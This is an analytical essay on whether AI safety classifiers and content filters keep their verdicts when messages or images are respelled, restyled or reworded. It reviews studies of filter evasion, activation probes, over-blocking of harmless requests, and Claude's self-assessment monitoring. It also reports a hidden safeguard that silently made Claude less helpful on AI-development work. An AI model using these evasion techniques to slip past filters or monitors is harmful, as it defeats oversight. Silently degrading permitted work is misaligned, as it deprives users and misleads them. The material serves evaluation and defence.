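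Twenty people checked 210 of the altered pictures. Asked whether each picture was toxic, they gave an average score of 4.46 on a scale from 1 to 5, which supports the assumption that the changes did not affect the label. But that average covers all 21 changes, including mirrored text, which the paper acknowledges is hard for people to read. Missing mirrored text is a more understandable mistake for a service than missing a sentence in an unusual font.

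### When a changed picture deserves a different verdict

Moderate compression, resizing and small changes of brightness rarely change the label. Stronger changes do so when they destroy the content. In a separate test of OpenAI's service, Alecci and colleagues kept increasing the strength of each change, however much it damaged the image. With one kind of noise, every image that the service had flagged was eventually labelled "safe". At the highest strengths, some of those labels may have been correct because too little of the picture remained.

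Cropping is less predictable. It can remove a weapon from a photograph and leave a harmless portrait, or remove the context that made an image acceptable, such as the caption of a news photograph or the surgical drapes around a wound. Mirroring usually makes no difference, but it reverses a swastika, whose direction can help distinguish a Nazi emblem from a Buddhist symbol. Converting an image to black and white can matter if a policy treats visible blood as graphic, because the blood may then look like a dark stain.

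Style is harder still, because a policy may treat a restyled photograph as art or medical illustration. Qu and colleagues judged content and intention regardless of style, so a painted version of an unsafe photograph stayed unsafe, though they acknowledged that this is an open question. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), by contrast, treated all artistic nudity as safe in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*. A filter that allows a painted nude may therefore be wrong by one study's standard and right by the other's. The flips under oil-painting style in *UnsafeBench* are errors only if the policy ignores style.

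Riccio and colleagues tested three nudity classifiers on 143 contemporary works that social media companies had censored and 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt. The classifiers flagged 21.5% to 47.9% of the censored works and 7.4% to 35.8% of the WikiArt nudes. The classifier that flagged the least art also caught only 72% of a set of pornographic images, compared with about 95% for the other two, so it was more permissive about nudity in general and not necessarily better at recognizing art.

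Verdicts also varied between painters. All three classifiers flagged 11 of 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova but only 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. Style probably contributed, although the painters' choice of pose and setting may explain some of the difference.

One way to make a filter recognize art is to compare the image with harmless concepts as well as harmful ones. If a painted style lowers an image's similarity to every concept by about the same amount, it may change the decision of a filter that uses a fixed threshold for one forbidden concept, but the order of the concepts stays the same. Riccio and colleagues tried this comparison with CLIP, using five phrases for pornography and five for artistic nudity. Their method allowed 84.7% of the censored works and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes, and caught 82.8% of the pornographic images. It was better than all three classifiers on art, but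 two of them caught more pornography. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompts, comparing them with sets of harmless and harmful concepts after a small trained network has adjusted CLIP's vectors.

### Training on changed images

As with misspelled text, developers can train an image filter on altered copies that keep their original labels. This technique, called augmentation, often changes an image's size, colors or sharpness. Random cropping is also common, but it is risky for safety filters because it can remove the only harmful part of a picture. If the cropped copy is still labeled "unsafe", the classifier learns to associate the harmless background with harm.

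The OASIS researchers tried augmentation on their research pipeline. They used 1,000 altered pictures that had fooled it to retrain both the program that reads the text and the classifier that judges it. Across the 20 kinds of change they retested, the average error rate fell from 84% to 14%, while accuracy on the original texts stayed about the same. The retrained pipeline had been trained on these kinds of change, so the result doesn't show how it would handle new ones. The added examples were also all toxic, and the researchers didn't measure whether the pipeline began to block harmless text in unusual fonts.

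Training on one style may not help with another. Riccio and colleagues retrained their three classifiers on WikiArt nudes and pornographic images. All three then classified more than 95% of new images from these two sources correctly, but they allowed only about 60% of the censored contemporary works. The classifier that had been the most permissive allowed 57.9% of these works, down from 78.5% before retraining. About two-thirds of the works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, which may look more like the pornographic images than like WikiArt paintings.

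More varied training data gave better results in *UnsafeBench*. Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA on most of their web and generated images to make a filter, PerspectiveVision. Its F1 averaged 0.836 on five other image collections, slightly above GPT-4V's 0.830. When faint noise was added to the images, it kept 98.6% of its correct verdicts on the study's own test images and 96.6% on another set of generated images. A simpler classifier built on CLIP had a higher F1 than PerspectiveVision on the study's own test images (0.859 against 0.844), but averaged only 0.752 on the other collections.

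Helbling and colleagues used their pairs for a different kind of augmentation, in which the small edit changes the label. They trained simple classifiers on 2 to 32 images per class and added an edited safe version of each unsafe image. This improved results on new images, because the classifiers could no longer rely on the background, which was the same in both versions. But such pairs are hard to make. An automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers then rejected 23% of the rest.

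### Reading the text and judging the whole prompt

A developer can also extract the text from a picture and send it to a text classifier. This is necessary for services that apply fewer rules to images than to text. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, checks for hate and harassment only in text, so a hateful sentence that it would flag as text may pass as a picture. Extracting the sentence solves this problem if the program reads it correctly. The text classifier in the OASIS study's research pipeline could check only the text that the reading program extracted, and a misread letter has the same effect as a misspelling.

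Checking the text and the image separately also fails when neither is harmful alone. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) studied prompts that combined the same written question with different text inside the picture. The request was harmless when the picture contained a recipe for pizza dough, but harmful when it contained a description of a serious crime. A filter that reads only the question must give both prompts the same verdict. The vision-language models in the study received both the question and the picture but paid little attention to the text in the picture, so their internal representations of the harmless and harmful prompts were hard to tell apart. Rewriting the question to reflect what the picture showed made the representations more distinct.

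Guards therefore need to judge the text and picture together for some prompts, but current guards do this unreliably. The 15 models in *Omni-UBench* caught an average of only 39% of the harmful combinations, and they flagged 46% of the harmless pictures that came with suspicious wording. A developer could also check the text and the picture separately and block the prompt if any check finds harm. Like scoring a message both before and after correcting its spelling, this would catch more harmful prompts but block more harmless ones.

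## What the flips show about learned features

When a classifier changes its verdict because someone reworded or respelled a message, it seems to be reacting to the writing instead of the request. Some researchers go further and conclude that such a classifier never learned to recognize harm. The argument has two premises:

1. Whether a message is harmful does not depend on its surface form.
2. The classifier's verdict changes with the surface form.
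3. Therefore, the classifier has learned surface cues and not harm.

For label-preserving changes, the first premise holds by definition, and a flip establishes the second. But together they prove only that the verdict depends on something besides harm. A classifier can recognize harm and still let surface form affect its score. Suppose it computes

log-odds = a × h + b × s − c

where h is how harmful the message is, s is a surface feature such as an alarming word, and c is a constant. If changing s alone flips the verdict, b can't be 0, but the flip reveals nothing about a. A classifier with a = 4 and b = 0.5 judges mostly by harm, while one with a = 0 and b = 4 ignores harm completely, and both can flip.

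A flip rate measures how often a classifier's verdict changes when the surface form changes but the harm stays the same. Testing whether the classifier responds to harm also takes the opposite experiment, which changes the harm and keeps the surface form as similar as possible. Helbling and colleagues did this with pictures by editing out only the weapon or the insulting gesture. A classifier that has learned harm should change its verdict when the harm changes and keep it when only the surface form does.

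### Other reasons for a flip

A classifier that scored messages only on harm, with a little random error, would still flip on messages near the threshold. Small random errors are a less plausible explanation for the flips from confident scores that Pinneri and Louizos found.

A classifier may also have learned that a subject is dangerous but fail to recognize a word for it, such as "VIRUS", because the word's tokens were rare in training. This is a weakness, but training on more text in that form may fix it. A paraphrase in common words is a cleaner test of what the classifier has learned, because the tokens in both versions were common in training.

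Developers sometimes set the threshold low on purpose. Anthropic describes a two-stage system in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first classifier can produce more false positives because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), false refusals and added computation limited the practical use of an earlier system, which refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computation by 23%.

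Lowering the threshold can cause flips without any change in what the classifier has learned. Suppose a developer lowers it from 0.5 to 0.05. A harmless message with a score of 0.04 has log-odds of −3.18, just below the new threshold's −2.94. If edits shift the log-odds randomly with a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, a single edit gets this message blocked about 38% of the time. At the old threshold, that would happen less than once in 20,000 edits.

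Each explanation predicts flips in different places and suggests a different remedy:

| Explanation | Where flips should occur | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Score near the threshold | Borderline messages, even after a placebo change | Averaging the scores of several variants |
| Poorly represented tokens | Messages whose key word became rare or split oddly | Restoring the usual spelling |
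| Threshold set low on purpose | Harmless messages on sensitive subjects | Raising the threshold, at some cost in recall |
| Learned surface cue | Messages that gain or lose the cue, even at confident scores | Training data in which the cue appears equally often in harmful and harmless text |

### Probes that learned to recognize a collection

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of experiment on probes. Earlier studies had found that harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly separated activations in a language model, and several teams had built safety classifiers that relied on this separation. Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes were detecting patterns in the writing.

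They used seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each prompt, they recorded the model's last-layer activations at the last token. They then trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible gap. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, with at most 500 from each.

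The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Dolly is another harmless collection, and HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests.

| Harmful training prompts | New prompts from the same collections | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
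| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The probes classified familiar prompts almost perfectly but labeled most unfamiliar ones harmless, which was correct for Dolly but wrong for HarmBench and AdvBench. Even the best probe missed more than half of the harmful requests in each of those two collections. In the Gemma and Llama families, probes on the larger model detected fewer harmful requests from both collections than probes on the smaller one.

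For comparison, the researchers trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short runs of words. For each one, it adds

ln(P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless))

to the log-odds, so a word ten times as common in harmful prompts adds 2.3. On familiar collections, this classifier was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

Vocabulary alone can therefore separate these collections, but this doesn't prove that the probes relied on it. Harmful requests use different words from requests for recipes, and a probe that perfectly detected harm itself would also score close to 100%. The results from the model's first layer are more suggestive, because probes there reached 94% to 98% on familiar collections even though the model had barely begun to combine words into meanings.

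### Harmless rewrites of harmful requests

In the next experiment, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in each harmful request with innocent ones while keeping the sentence pattern, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then gave the rewrites to probes trained on the original collection.

The probes correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of the harmless rewrites. Their accuracy recovered after GPT-4o reworded those rewrites to change their sentence patterns. The table shows the results for probes that used Alpaca as their harmless collection.

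| Model | Harmful collection | Original prompts | Harmless rewrites | Rewrites with new sentence patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

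Single words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest. The collection focuses on alarming words used innocently, as in "How to kill a Python process".

The underlying models did much better when the researchers asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful. Three of the models correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize harm but the probes do not use this ability.

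### Why a narrow training set produces this result

Wang and colleagues argue that this reliance on superficial patterns is inherent to probing, since changing the type of classifier, the layer or the underlying model did not help much. But they trained every probe on just two collections, and in such a small training set, style and harm almost always go together.

An invented example shows what follows. Suppose the activations contain two numbers: x, for how closely a prompt resembles the harmful collection in style, and y, for how harmful it is. All the harmful training prompts are at (4, 1) and all the harmless ones at (0, 0). The boundary with the widest gap runs halfway between the two points:

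4x + y = 8.5

The probe labels a prompt "harmful" if 4x + y is above 8.5. A harmless rewrite in the old style is at (4, 0) and scores 16, so the probe flags it. A harmful request in a new style is at (0, 1) and scores 1, so the probe misses it. Wang and colleagues observed both kinds of failure. The probe makes these errors even though the activations contain y, a perfect measure of harm. If the developer adds both kinds of prompt to the training set with their correct labels, the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes becomes y = 0.5, and the probe's output no longer depends on style.

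The example also shows why the recovery after rewording is weak evidence. A rewrite with a new sentence pattern is at (0, 0), which the probe correctly labels "harmless". But the probe gives that label to everything in the new style, including the harmful request at (0, 1). Wang and colleagues would have needed to reword the original harmful requests in the same way to show that the probes could still tell them from harmless ones.

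Some of the harmless rewrites may also have been unfairly hard to classify. The researchers asked GPT-4o for innocent words that looked or sounded like the dangerous ones, and gave "lauder clothes" as an example replacement for "launder money". A classifier that copes well with misspellings might reasonably read "lauder" as "launder". The researchers reported how well the underlying models judged the original collections when asked directly, but not how well the models judged the rewrites, so it's unclear how much of the error came from strange wording.

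The study is still a strong warning about small training sets. The probes did very well on the usual test, which uses held-out prompts from the same collections, but they would have been nearly useless as filters for other harmful requests.

### Probes with broader training

Probes trained on more varied data can do much better. The cyber probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* was trained on more than a million labeled passages and caught 93.1% of harmful test passages. A monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7% of the same passages. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters, so a small classifier can extract useful information from activations if it is trained well enough.

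How the researchers collected the data may matter as much as how much they collected. Their training scenarios covered techniques such as network scanning, which is harmful in an attack and harmless in authorized work. They also labeled each request, action or explanation separately. When an AI agent refused a harmful request, they labeled the request harmful and the refusal harmless, though both might mention the same crime. The probe's training data therefore included many cases in which x and y from the example above differed.

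The 93.1% comes from records of the same general kind as the training data, so it is more comparable to the 98% and above in *False Sense of Security* than to the results on new collections. A language model supplied the training labels, and the main comparison didn't measure flips. The result therefore shows that probes can work, but not that this probe ignores surface form.

*GAVEL* (2026) found that separate classifiers trained on activations for each category of misuse overgeneralized and produced more false positives. It proposes detecting smaller elements and combining them with rules. For example, a rule for extortion could require both a threat and a demand for money. This approach achieved an AUC above 0.98 across nine categories of misuse when tested on the activations of the language model Mistral-7B. It had almost no false positives, even on harmless conversations chosen to be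 difficult.

Synthetic tests need particular care, because a program that writes both the harmful and the harmless examples may give them different styles. Anthropic reports that its classifier for nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of harmful queries in a preliminary test on synthetic data, with no false positives and an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test examples were harmful. The false-positive rate was therefore measured on the remaining 27%, and it is most informative if many of those examples used alarming words in innocent ways.

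### Trigger words and the audit of Twitch

*False positive*, a post by the developer Hawkes on OpenAI's forum, reports that OpenAI's moderation service flagged "Is elimination the easiest method here?" for self-harm and violence. The question was about solving equations, and the word "elimination" may have triggered the flag. The result improved once Hawkes included the earlier conversation, which suggests that the service had too little context to tell which meaning applied. One example can't show whether the word would still trigger a flag when its meaning was clear.

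In a larger study, *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitch, a live-streaming platform where viewers chat during broadcasts. Twitch's AutoMod tool uses machine learning to hold back unwanted messages, and streamers choose how strict it is. In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers sent comments from four research collections to private test channels, using the strictest setting except when comparing settings.

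| Collection | Hateful comments blocked | Harmless comments blocked | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC, real comments | 19% | 9% | 0.55 |
| DynaHate, written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% | 0.50 |
| ToxiGen, machine-generated implicit hate | 7% | 2% | 0.53 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, real comments | 6% | 3% | 0.52 |
| All four | 22% | 16% | 0.53 |

AutoMod's balanced accuracy, calculated here from the published rates, was barely better than chance. The language models the researchers tested with Twitch's community guidelines did better. A language model that checked AutoMod's mistakes found no profanity in 89.8% of the hateful comments AutoMod had missed, but did find it in nearly 73% of the harmless DynaHate comments AutoMod had blocked.

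To test the role of slurs, Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful comments without slurs that AutoMod had missed, and replaced the names of groups with slurs for the same groups. AutoMod blocked all 110. These were flips under a label-preserving change, since the comments were already hateful. But a slur also makes a comment more offensive, so a classifier could reasonably give it a higher score. Some of the blocks may also have come from a fixed word list, which the researchers suspected Twitch had because some messages with slurs disappeared before AutoMod reported on them.

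In the opposite experiment, the researchers chose 20 sensitive expressions other than slurs and had GPT-4o use them in harmless statements that were educational or empowering. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these statements at its strictest setting. Many of these blocks probably violated Twitch's own guidelines, which allow some sensitive words in an empowering context when the intent is clear.

A low threshold explains little of this result, because AutoMod still blocked 89.5% of the statements at a more lenient setting. In the two experiments, adding a slur changed the verdict on a comment that was already hateful, and AutoMod blocked most innocent uses of sensitive words. Together, these findings are much stronger evidence than a flip rate alone, and they suggest that AutoMod gave far more weight to vocabulary than to meaning for the words tested.

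The researchers deliberately chose sensitive expressions, so 98.5% isn't AutoMod's false-positive rate in ordinary chat. AutoMod also didn't use the rest of the conversation. When the researchers sent 100 hateful comments alone and then mixed them with 100 harmless ones, it blocked the same 35 both times. Ignoring harmless chatter between messages is sensible, but a system that classifies each message separately can't use an earlier message to tell whether someone is quoting a slur or using it.

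Other services may have similar problems. Shukla and colleagues note that Hartmann and colleagues studied five commercial services and also found that they blocked too little implicit hate and too much educational text. The services often relied on group names, such as "black".

### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, users complained that the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked harmless messages, including simple greetings and single words such as "cancer". The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the user received a notice.

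If the complaints are accurate, they show false positives but not flips, because showing a flip would require a second version of the same request. "Cancer" could be a trigger word for a biology classifier, but the complaint is also consistent with a classifier that flags almost any short message about biology. A blocked greeting is even harder to interpret because it contains no obvious cue. The classifier may have reacted to something else in the conversation or made a random error.

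Anthropic's apology that month concerned a different safeguard, which had made Fable 5 less helpful, without telling the user, on requests about developing advanced language models. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic called this the wrong tradeoff and promised to make the safeguard visible. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards have to be more robust because people can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives.

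Anthropic later gave a more direct explanation for false positives in cybersecurity. It says it blocks some harmless requests on purpose, as a "safety margin", and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request must look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic doesn't intend to block debugging, secure coding or discussions of well-known security practices, and says any such blocks are probably false positives caused by the margin.

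This supports the low-threshold explanation, at least for requests near the boundary. A question about scanning a network might score 0.2 and fall inside a wide margin even if the classifier represents its meaning well. The margin doesn't explain a blocked greeting well, because a greeting should score near zero. Anthropic's post covers only the cybersecurity classifiers, so it can't explain what happened with "cancer".

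*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is more informative than a collection of complaints because it systematically measured how often the classifier blocked harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with Opus 4.8 as a control. It notes that Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model, so the rates apply only to the time of the test. Someone could also measure a flip rate by sending each question along with a separate, reworded copy.

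Per-subject results matter because an overall average can hide heavy blocking of a few users. Tech Jack Solutions makes this point about Anthropic's figure that less than 5% of sessions trigger the classifiers. For example, the average would be 5% if nine in ten users triggered them in 1% of sessions and the remaining tenth, perhaps biologists and security engineers, triggered them in 41%.

Anthropic's classifiers reportedly blocked fewer harmless biology questions later. The online summary *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biosecurity Guardrails, Reducing False Positives by 85%* attributes the reduction to updated classifiers. Without knowing their recall before and after the update, we can't tell from the 85% figure whether the classifiers became better at recognizing harm or Anthropic just raised the threshold for blocking.

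### Whether stronger models flip less

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that detecting misuse is a capability like any other, so more powerful general models should be better at it. Several results fit this view. The models in *False Sense of Security* recognized harm well when asked directly, language models did better than AutoMod, and frontier models barely changed their verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote agents' actions. But StepGuard, which has only four billion parameters, was also steady in that test, so a small model can give stable verdicts too.

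Anthropic's self-assessment method relies on the model's general ability. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude judges each conversation after it answers. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model reuses its earlier processing of the conversation.

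On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was also a language model, following written instructions, so these percentages measure agreement with another model. If the same alarming words led both models to make the same mistakes, those mistakes would count as correct and make the results look better than they should.

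Anthropic tested four models of different sizes, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). The 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two figures probably come from different tests and aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then tested the model on the missing category. Recall barely fell, and for fraud it stayed at roughly 80% to 90% or higher. This is better evidence that the model learned a general concept of harm than high accuracy on familiar categories, since it couldn't have learned cues for fraud from the safety examples. The result contrasts with the failure of some probes on new collections. But the test changed the subject of the conversations,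 and a model can handle a new kind of crime well while still being sensitive to spelling or language.

Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as a way to detect misuse, but their main results don't measure whether its verdicts stay the same when spelling, wording or language changes. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses self-assessment for later review instead of blocking messages as they arrive. A flip would therefore change which conversations Anthropic's staff examine, but not the answer the user gets.

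High recall does limit how often verdicts can flip. Suppose a classifier has recall R on a set of harmful originals and the same recall on one variant of each. A pair flips only if the classifier misses exactly one of the two versions, so

pair flip rate ≤ 2 × min(R, 1 − R)

If a classifier's recall is 96%, at most 8% of the harmful pairs can flip. The limit is 44% at a recall of 78%, but only 32% at 16%, because a classifier that misses most harmful messages labels few of them "unsafe", and a pair flips only when exactly one version gets that label. A model whose recall improves from 16% to 78% could therefore flip more often than before. For harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 1% on both versions limits the pair flip rate to 2%.

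These limits apply only if the error rates stay the same on the variants. If recall fell from 96% on ordinary English conversations to 60% on the same conversations in romanized Hindi, at least 36% of the pairs would flip.

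## How developers test for invariance

A test for invariance needs pairs of messages that deserve the same verdict. It also needs a way to separate the flips that a change causes from the flips that random variation would have caused anyway. A developer can run one in seven steps:

1. Choose the changes, such as capitals, typing errors or translation, from what people who use the product actually write.
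2. Generate one or more variants of each message.
3. Confirm that each variant deserves the same label as its original.
4. Run the originals and variants through the same version of the classifier, with the same settings.
5. Run a placebo change on the same messages and subtract its flips.
6. Report newly blocked and newly allowed messages separately, for each category of content.
7. Repeat the test whenever the classifier changes.

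### Invariance tests and metamorphic relations

Programmers had the idea behind invariance testing long before anyone tried it on a safety classifier. Testing a program usually requires knowing the correct output for each input, and for many programs nobody does. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces one solution, metamorphic testing, to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu. The method compares a program's outputs with one another. For example, a program that squares numbers must return the same result for 7 and −7, and a tester can check this without knowing that the result should be 49. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation, and it can supply many tests because a program can apply it to every available input.

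*Beyond Accuracy* introduced CheckList in 2020, a routine for testing language software that includes an invariance test drawing on metamorphic testing. The developer fills in a table whose rows are abilities, such as coping with typing errors or negation, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels. An invariance test makes edits that preserve the label and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional test makes an edit that should move the prediction in one direction, if at all. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the tweet seem more positive. For a safety classifier, the three tests might check that it blocks a plain threat, that it also blocks a misspelled copy, and that adding a second threat doesn't lower the score.

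The researchers tested sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative, on unlabeled tweets to airlines. The table shows how often three commercial services failed invariance tests.

| Change | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighboring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| One place name replaced with another | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| One person's name replaced with another | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
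| Random link or username added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |

At all three companies, a meaningless link or username (last row) changed more predictions than a typing error did, so much of the services' apparent weakness on spelling may be a general instability in their predictions.

A model can pass an invariance test even when its prediction is wrong. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research, including 11 for content moderation, in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They applied 36 of the 191 to three language models in about 560,000 tests of general language tasks. In about 27% of the tests, the model's answer to the original text was wrong but the model satisfied the relation. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the model violated the relation. The tests missed almost three-quarters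 of the wrong answers because a model that misunderstands a text often misunderstands the variant in the same way.

### Eleven relations from real messages

In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied metamorphic testing to commercial content filters. Three annotators read 2,000 messages from Twitter, a British forum about spam texts, the shopping site Taobao and a collection of abusive Chinese posts. They judged 1,476 to be toxic and thought the senders had altered 121 of these to get past a filter. The researchers used those 121 to derive eleven relations, each describing a change that should leave a toxic message toxic. Six relations change characters, for example by swapping letters, and four change whole words, for example by switching to another language. The last adds harmless sentences around the message.

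A program then altered the words most typical of each toxic collection. The researchers tested Google's service (Jigsaw's Perspective) on English texts, and Baidu's and Huawei's on Chinese ones. They started only with messages that the service had already labeled toxic, and computed

error-finding rate = variants labeled harmless / variants generated

This is a pair flip rate that counts only flips from blocked to allowed. The maximum rates in the abstract are 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei, although the detailed results for Baidu go up to 52.2%. Each maximum is for one kind of change to one kind of content. The averages below are calculated from the published rates and give equal weight to 11 kinds of change. They leave out one other kind of change, which every classifier handled without a mistake.

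| Service and content | Toxic originals caught | Average error-finding rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, abuse | 80% | 56% | 83.9% |
| Google, pornography | 31% | 27% | 51.6% |
| Baidu, abuse | 65% | 18% | 38.0% |
| Baidu, pornography | 59% | 26% | 42.4% |
| Baidu, spam | 28% | 35% | 52.2% |
| Huawei, abuse | 39% | 46% | 77.4% |
| Huawei, pornography | 55% | 33% | 49.3% |
| Huawei, spam | 29% | 49% | 82.5% |

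An error-finding rate doesn't measure how often a classifier fails on ordinary traffic. All the original messages were toxic, so the rate doesn't cover errors on harmless ones. The changes imitated people trying to evade a filter, and the program altered every target word in a message. Altering only half of those words led to significantly fewer errors. In the researchers' sample, senders had altered about 8% of the toxic messages. If Google's average rate of 56% applied only to that 8%, the alterations would make its service miss about 5% of the toxic messages it would otherwise have caught. Even this is a rough guess, because the four collections don't represent any service's traffic.

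The test uses only messages that the service caught in their original form, so it ignores the ones that the service missed. Google's error-finding rate was half as high for pornography as for abuse, which makes the service look steadier on pornography, but it had caught only 31% of the pornographic originals. If altering the missed messages did not lead the service to catch any of them, it would detect about 23% of altered pornographic messages and 35% of altered abusive ones.

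The highest rate for Google, which comes from abbreviation, needs particular caution. The program reduced target words to their first letters, and a reader may be unable to guess a word from its initial. The message may then no longer be toxic, and the service may have been right to allow it. Two annotators checked 1,100 altered messages and rated their toxicity at 4.51 out of 5 on average. But this average covers all the relations, so it could be high even if one of them often makes text unreadable.

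Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a classifier. They trained a BERT model on abusive and ordinary tweets, then retrained it with 300 altered messages that had fooled it. Its error-finding rates fell from 12.0–81.4% to 0–5.9%, while its accuracy on the original test set fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%. These results are for the researchers' own model, not for any of the commercial services. All 300 added messages were toxic, and the study didn't test altered harmless ones, so the model may just have learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of abuse.

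### The same method for sound

In *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to recordings. They collected 2,000 clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok and derived 14 relations. Twelve alter the signal, for example its speed, volume or echo, and the other two alter pronunciation or fluency. Most audio filters appear to transcribe speech and then classify the text, so a transcription error can affect the verdict much as a misspelling does.

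The average error-finding rates were 16.7% for NextData, 18.3% for Assembly AI, 35.1% for Baidu, 38.6% for Gladia and 51.1% for Tencent. These figures appear as maximums in the abstract but as averages in the results section, where rates for single changes reach 84.8%. The samples were small, at 33 to 99 original clips for each service and category.

One of the changes shifts the sound between the left and right channels without altering any words. It changed about half of Baidu's classifications of insulting speech, but none of those from Gladia, Assembly AI or NextData. A listener's difficulty in understanding the clip is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

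Retraining a research model on altered clips brought its error-finding rates close to zero. The researchers also noticed slightly lower accuracy on harmless audio, as one would expect if the model had become more inclined to call any altered clip toxic.

### Confirming that the label stays the same

Automatic rewriting often changes the correct label. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) used four popular testing programs to write 8,000 variants for five language classifiers. The classifiers appeared to fail on 3,262 of them, or 41%. People then examined 500 of these apparent failures and found that the rewriting had changed the correct label in 44% of them. If that sample was typical, the real failure rate was about 23%.

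Replacing a word with a synonym can change a sentence's meaning. In one variant, a phone "100% charged" became a phone "100% indicted", because the two words are synonyms in the legal sense. A common safeguard is to compare the two sentences' vectors and reject the variant if they are too far apart, but this misses many small edits that change the meaning. In BERT, for example, the vectors for "accept" and "reject" have a cosine similarity of 0.846. *AEON* instead compares the few words around each edit as well as the whole sentence, and estimates how natural the result sounds. Filtering variants this way lowered the share of false alarms from 44% to 26%, which is still too high for developers to trust the results without a human check.

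Repeating a test doesn't reliably separate real failures from false alarms caused by faulty rewriting. Cho and colleagues checked 967 reported failures by hand and judged 62% to be real. Faulty rewriting caused most of the false alarms. When they ran failed tests ten times in all, 46% of the false alarms from faulty rewriting failed every time, compared with 21% of the real failures. A variant whose meaning has changed is misleading on every run, so even the most repeatable flips need checking.

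For spelling and grammar, the difficult cases depend on the sentence and the policy. The examples in the table are invented.

| Change | Original | Variant | Possible change of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case | I can't stand the Polish in this house. | I can't stand the polish in this house. | People become furniture polish |
| Lower case | She gave him AIDS. | She gave him aids. | A disease may become hearing aids |
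| Capitals | I know where you live. | I KNOW WHERE YOU LIVE. | Shouting may turn a remark into a threat |
| Plural | That Canadian is a liar. | Canadians are liars. | An insult to one person becomes a claim about a nationality |

The "Polish" pair doesn't belong in an invariance test, because a hate speech classifier should treat the two sentences differently. Whether the "AIDS" pair belongs depends on context. Many people type the disease's name in lowercase, and if the next sentence mentions a blood test, the correct label stays the same. A list of risky words can help a developer find such pairs, but somebody has to read the sentences to decide which pairs to keep.

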